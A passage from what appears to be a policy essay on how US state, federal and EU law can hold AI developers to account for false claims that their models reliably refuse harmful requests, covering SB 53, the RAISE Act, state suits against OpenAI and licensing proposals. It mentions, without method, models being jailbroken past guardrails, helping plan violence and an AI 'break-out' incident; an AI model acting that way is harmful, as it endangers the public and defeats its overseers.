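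Reports that reach the state are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual summary without names, from which legislators will learn how many incidents there were but not whose assurances failed.

In the hypothetical case, the best witness would be a member of the red team who had seen the model fail before the briefing. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They can report a suspected violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the developer may not use a contract to stop them or retaliate if they do.

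If the company fires an employee who made a report and she sues, she has to show only that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. This helps her because the company holds the emails that explain the dismissal. But she must have had reasonable cause to believe she was reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, so a warning about ordinary explosives might not qualify. The late amendments also removed these protections for contractors, who do some of the red-teaming.

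### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The Act therefore does not cover a false assurance made in December 2026, though a company that repeated it in January could be liable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a ban on false statements that closely resembles California's, so the bombing plan would probably raise the same problem of definition.

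The amended Act is also weaker than the original. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final version does not require third-party audits or protect whistleblowers. The Act does give developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office will be able to write detailed rules, which could make the Act more useful than its penalties suggest.

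Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three states' laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports rather than approval before release.

Under the EU's AI Act, the company can be fined for a misleading answer, even if it was only negligent, if the European Commission formally asks how often its model refuses such requests and the company repeats the false assurance. For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, several hundred times California's limit for one violation. Telling American congressional staff something false is not in itself an offence under the Act.

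The Commission can also act on the weak safeguard itself. Providers of the most capable models must test them adversarially and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks to the public. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is one way to show compliance. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework and report to the AI Office on how they applied it to each model. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way. One unsafe answer about a bomb would probably not prove a breach, but it would give the Commission a good reason to ask for the company's test results.

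### Consumer protection

State consumer law has produced most of the litigation, partly because it doesn't depend on a definition of catastrophe. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by pointing to OpenAI's page on parental controls and saying "Not so" in response.

Under Florida's law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was deceptive. A developer that never tested its model could be liable for claiming that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, because the developer should have checked.

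In one of its ten counts, Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. In another, it alleges fraud based on the advertising line "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The other counts include negligence, defective design and public nuisance, so the state could lose its deception claims and still win on others.

The penalty depends largely on how a court counts violations. If one sentence on a website is one violation, the maximum is $10,000, which is negligible for OpenAI. If each person the sentence misled is a separate violation, the maximum for a million people would be $10 billion. ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, according to the complaint.

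In the hypothetical case, the sentence on the website could support such a claim because it helps to sell the product. The same sentence in a committee briefing probably could not, because Florida's law covers trade and commerce and the staff were not looking to buy a chatbot.

Florida's suit against OpenAI was still at an early stage in the autumn. In September, a federal judge returned it to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that Florida had asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails.

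Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the suits share large identical passages and mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states cite guardrails that users can easily get around and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Much of their evidence concerns suicide, delusions and dangerous medical advice, but they also allege that ChatGPT has helped people plan violence.

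OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It said it would keep adding safeguards and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

The point about perfection is fair, because a safeguard that sometimes fails doesn't make every claim of safety false. But the states only have to show that OpenAI gave reasonable customers a better impression of the product than the facts supported, and a company doesn't refute that by admitting imperfection only after it is sued.

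OpenAI has a better argument about timing. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the allegations may all predate August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states replied that it was far from clear the new version was less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, had found that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended. Even if the new version were safe, that would help OpenAI resist an injunction more than it would excuse earlier statements.

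Texas sued on 23 October, seeking the same $10,000 per violation and also naming Altman personally. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, reports that the state wants a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models. California sued in mid-November. Its Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

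These suits may end without a ruling on whether OpenAI's statements were false. Meta settled with nearly every state in August over young people's use of social media, for $18 billion according to the Associated Press. A similar settlement could change OpenAI's products without giving legislators a court's view of what a company may say about its safeguards.

People who suffer harm can also sue, but they face different obstacles. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that, in three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company. In the hypothetical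 case, nobody was hurt, so no victim could sue.

### Investors

Investors can sue over a false assurance if the developer sells shares to the public and the falsehood matters to the share price. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a material misstatement, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The SEC can bring its own case without proving reliance or losses.

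Suppose the company repeated "our model reliably refuses" in its annual report while its red team was recording failures every week. If GAO then published its test and the shares fell by 10%, investors would have some basis for a lawsuit. If the shares didn't move, investors would have trouble showing a loss, even though the statement was still false.

The rules are stricter for the document a company files when it first sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue the company over a material falsehood in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic, which had confidentially filed to go public by June 2026, therefore had a strong reason to describe its safeguards accurately.

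Regulators have already punished exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers agreed to pay the SEC a total of $400,000 for misrepresenting how they used AI. Those claims were much easier to check than a developer's claims about its safeguards would be, because the SEC only had to find out whether the firms used AI as they said.

### False statements to Congress

The federal law on false statements doesn't require an oath, but it covers only some of what companies tell Congress. Apart from certain administrative matters, the statement has to be part of an investigation or review that a committee or other congressional body has authorised. The law could cover a false answer to Josh Hawley's 16 questions about the OpenAI break-out, because his Senate subcommittee had opened an investigation. It probably would not cover a false answer to Greg Casar and his colleagues,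 because they wrote as individual members.

The law could apply to the hypothetical briefing if the committee had requested it as part of a review of AI safeguards, but not if it was a courtesy call from a lobbyist. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. A policy executive who repeated what the engineers had told her, and believed it, would have committed no crime.

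Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to Congress about matters such as when a Moscow property project had ended. Prosecutors could compare his account with dated records. A claim that an AI model "reliably refuses" harmful requests is harder to prove false, because "reliably" has no fixed meaning and the speaker could say that refusing 99 times in 100 is reliable.

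The same statute applies more broadly to statements made to the executive branch, which don't have to be part of a committee investigation to be covered. A developer that knowingly gave CAISI or the Commerce Department false test results would therefore run a greater legal risk than one that misled a legislator in an informal conversation.

### Where accountability fails

A careful lawyer could remove most of the legal risk from the hypothetical assurance by changing a few words. "Our model is designed to refuse requests to plan attacks" stays true when the design fails. "We believe our safeguards are the strongest available" is an opinion, which is false in the ordinary sense only if the company doesn't believe it. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 securities case, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can also mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut its basis. That helps investors,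 but they still have to find the omitted facts.

Promises are similar. Most of the companies gave vague ones after GAO's test, and to show that a vague promise was false, someone would usually have to prove that the company never intended to keep it.

Companies can also avoid false statements by saying nothing. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, but developers design those assessments themselves and can redact trade secrets and security details. They don't have to publish how often a model helped plan an ordinary bombing. Investors also can't use Rule 10b-5, a securities fraud rule, to sue over pure silence. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they can sue over an omission only if it makes another statement misleading.

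Finding the proof is even harder. An attorney general who wanted to rely on GAO's test would have to get the unpublished transcripts from GAO or the companies. She would also have to show what the company knew when it made the statement, which a later test of a newer version would not establish.

States can compel this evidence if they are prepared to investigate. In August, California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. The state sued less than two months later. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of attorneys general had also demanded answers from the company and suggested that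 it might have broken consumer and privacy laws. But these inquiries followed a spectacular failure that OpenAI itself disclosed, and a safeguard that quietly failed one time in 20 would be much less likely to prompt a subpoena.

### Whether harsher liability would make companies say less

If every inaccurate statement about safety could cost a company billions, its lawyers would tell it to say less about safety. Some of the most useful evidence about safeguards comes from admissions that no law clearly required. For example, Anthropic published UK AISI's unfinished findings about Fable 5, and OpenAI disclosed that the institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. A company more afraid of liability might have published only basic facts, such as the model's release date and supported languages.

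The October suits give this argument some support. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in as evidence against the company. An executive at another developer could reasonably conclude that being candid about an incident would help plaintiffs.

SB 53 creates a similar problem because it penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework. A company that promises 100 hours of testing and does 90 is in breach, but it might not be if it had promised only "appropriate" testing and done ten. Companies must publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days, so they can't weaken one in secret. But the Act does little to stop a new developer from starting with a vague one.

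The argument is persuasive against heavy penalties for honest mistakes, and California's good-faith exception largely addresses it. It is much weaker as a defence of companies that knowingly make false statements, since legislators lose nothing useful if those statements stop. Current state penalties are also not especially harsh. Texas puts OpenAI's value at over $1.4 trillion, so SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is less than a millionth of that.

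Legislators can also prevent silence by requiring companies to publish certain facts, such as the number of attacks in a test and the share that succeeded. A company could then no longer avoid the risk of making a false statement by publishing nothing. Legislators could keep some incentive for candour by reducing the penalty for a company that corrects its own error before anyone else finds it.

### Proposals to shift the burden of proof

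Under all of these laws, someone outside the company generally has to show that an assurance was false. A licensing system would instead require the developer, which has the logs, the engineers and the money to run tests, to show that its safeguards worked before it could release the model.

Licensing would also require officials to decide what counts as proof. No developer can show that its model has no jailbreaks, so a licence would have to depend on something testable, such as whether the model withstands a set number of hours of attack by independent experts. The licensing body would need its own experts. Large developers would find the delay easier to bear than small ones. Licensing would be a poor remedy for altered open-weight models already on people's computers.

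Florida and Texas are asking judges for something close to licensing. If the court grants Texas's request, OpenAI will need a court-appointed expert's approval for new models, a requirement the legislature has never voted on. The order would bind only OpenAI, and that would be hard to justify if GAO is right that four companies' products have the same weakness.

Independent checks would shift less of the burden. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for an international "Manchester Compact" that would include such checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain plans to pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact could cover developers that no single state can regulate, but if it had no penalties, a company could still refuse to be checked, as Anthropic reportedly did with British testers in September.

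A new California bill would go further by stationing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Before the hypothetical briefing, such an auditor could have seen the red team's failures and challenged the statement meant for the committee. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

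A smaller reform could borrow from SB 53's whistleblower rules. Once an independent tester produced credible evidence against a specific assurance, the developer would have to hand over its test records and prove that the assurance was reasonable when made. The developer would keep its good-faith defence, but it could not win simply because the other side lacked those records. To prevent harassment by competitors, a court could first require the tester to reproduce the failure.

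Congress may block the states before any of this becomes law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which has not been formally introduced and would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. If passed as written, it could displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. General consumer laws such as Florida's would probably survive because they apply to every kind of product.
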